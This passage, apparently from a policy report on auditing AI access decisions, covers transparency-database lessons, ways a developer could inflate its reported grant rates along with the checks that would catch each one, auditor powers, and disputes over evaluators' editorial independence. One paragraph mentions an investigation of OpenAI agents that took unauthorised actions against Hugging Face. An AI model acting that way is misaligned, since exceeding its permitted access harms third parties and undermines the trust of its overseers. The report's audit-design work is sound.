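The three studies' samples overlap heavily, so their findings are not independent. The studies also describe a new system in its first autumn, and the Commission has since introduced standard templates for platforms' separate transparency reports. The problems the studies found are still likely to recur wherever companies fill in their own forms.

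Trujillo and colleagues found the inconsistencies partly by comparing the database with the platforms' own transparency reports. A record can look correct and still be wrong, and often only a second source will reveal the error. For AI access, the second source could be receipts that applicants hold or the system that activates accounts.

Different recording habits can also look like different policies. Drolsbach and Pröllochs calculated that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. TikTok may have been much stricter, or X may have recorded much less, and the counts don't show which. Access reports would have the same problem. If Ivy logs every informal email as a request and a rival logs only completed forms, Ivy will seem to refuse far more organisations, and its fuller reporting will make it look worse.

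Companies tend to use vague categories when a reporting form offers them. One of the most common reasons platforms gave in Drolsbach and Pröllochs' sample was that the content fell outside the "scope of the platform's service", which could mean almost anything. Platforms could also leave some fields blank, such as the language of the content. A form for access decisions should therefore have few optional fields, and a developer that uses "other" for more than, say, 5% of refusals should have to explain why.

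More basically, the database lists restrictions but not the posts a platform reviewed and left alone. Researchers can count how often a platform cites hate speech, but they can't calculate what share of reported posts it removed. A register of AI access decisions that listed only refusals would have the same limitation.

AI developers' access decisions are much easier to audit than the eight platforms' records because there are far fewer of them. The platforms sent about 3.5 million records a day, too many for anyone to read. If a developer makes 2,000 access decisions a year and a reviewer needs half an hour for each file, a regulator could check every one in 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work.

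### How a developer could improve its figures without opening access

Once a figure becomes public, a developer has a reason to improve the figure itself. Suppose 100 organisations ask for Ivy's top tier, and Ivy approves 50 and refuses 50. The table shows how it could raise its reported grant rate in three steps without admitting any of the 50 it refused:

| Step | Approvals counted | Refusals counted | Grant rate |
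|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Relabel 20 refusals as incomplete applications | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Add 80 easy approvals for a new, weaker tier | 130 | 30 | 81% |
| Attribute 20 refusals to the government | 130 | 10 | 93% |

Each step could have an innocent explanation. Some applications are incomplete, a weaker tier may be useful, and officials do give instructions. An outsider who saw only the final 93% figure would have no reason to question these steps.

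The checks have to fit the method:

| Method | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling refusals as incomplete | Incomplete applications rise as refusals fall | Read a sample of the files and see whether anything was missing |
| Renaming or splitting tiers | A series of figures stops or restarts | Report by ability, such as exploit writing, whatever the tier is called |
| Adding easy approvals | Approvals jump, but the top tier stays the same size | Publish a rate for each tier that applicants asked for |
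| Moving decisions to invitation | Applications dry up while the number of holders grows | Match every new holder to a recorded decision |
| Moving decisions to the government | More refusals carry the code for a government order | Compare the developer's count with the government's |

Programme names also change for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber became Daybreak, and Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its verification programme. Any series of figures organised by programme name would have ended in both cases, even though neither company had published figures it might want to hide. Tracking a fixed ability avoids this, provided someone outside the developer defines it.

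Ivy's figures can be compared with the government's only if both count the same thing. One instruction from an official might cover 15 applicants, so both reports should give the number of organisations affected. If Ivy attributes 20 refusals to officials and officials acknowledge five, the other 15 need an explanation. If the government publishes nothing, Ivy can attribute any number of refusals to it, and there will be no official figures to check them against.

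No list of checks will cover every method, because a developer that knows the checks can design around them. An auditor could choose some additional tests before the reporting period and keep them secret until the developer has submitted its figures, so that the developer couldn't prepare for them. If the auditor recorded the tests in a tamper-evident log, it could prove afterwards that it had not changed them.

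Penalties for false reporting also affect the quality of the data. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework, so it might not cover a voluntary report that invents a figure for the share of access requests granted. A reporting law should extend the ban to access figures and require a senior executive to sign them.

### What an auditor would need

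An auditor looking for drift would need the decision records, the other company records to check them against, and the freedom to question reviewers and executives. The Illinois audit offers some of the necessary powers:

| Need | Illinois audit | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Only for compliance with the law and the framework |
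| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay can't depend on the result | The developer still picks the auditor |
| Ability to analyse the records | Review on the developer's premises | The developer may restrict notes and copies |
| Publication | A redacted report within 30 days | The developer makes the redactions |

Restrictions on notes are tolerable when an auditor is checking whether a policy document exists, but they seriously hinder one who has to compare 2,000 applications and find pairs that differ only in whether the applicant is a competitor. The developer could instead provide a secure computer on its premises where the auditor can run its own analysis and keep its own working files.

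The rules on redaction are better. In both California and Illinois, a developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified.

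### The dispute over publishing reviews

Auditors' freedom to publish their findings became a point of conflict in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

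The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the companies were discussing whether to have staff observe the evaluators, and whether to stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew about earlier dealings, told Reuters that material a developer regards as its intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

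The companies' replies confirm part of this account. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide on their own methods and publications, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it made large cuts. Anthropic has therefore confirmed its right of approval, but the claim that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October rests on anonymous sources. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

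In an investigation from August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand logs, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its comments. They said they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions, apart from exclusions they marked.

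This may be a reasonable arrangement for an account of a technical incident. But an access audit's whole finding could be one number, such as the 26 qualified competitors that Ivy refused, and a change of emphasis could move that number from the first page to an appendix. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing before the audit which figures the auditor will publish, whatever they turn out to be.

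Trade secrets are also a weaker reason for editorial control here. A rival would learn nothing about how to train a model from the number of competitors that Anthropic refused. Customer names and contract values are sensitive, but an auditor can leave them out.

The protective measures under discussion would hinder an access audit more than a test of a model. An employee is unlikely to describe an executive's phone call while a colleague from the company listens. An auditor who can't work at two developers at once will struggle to notice when one grants a small security firm top-tier access and the other refuses it on the same documents. An audit firm could send a separate team to each developer and have a third person, bound to secrecy, compare the developers' decisions on applicants they had both reviewed.
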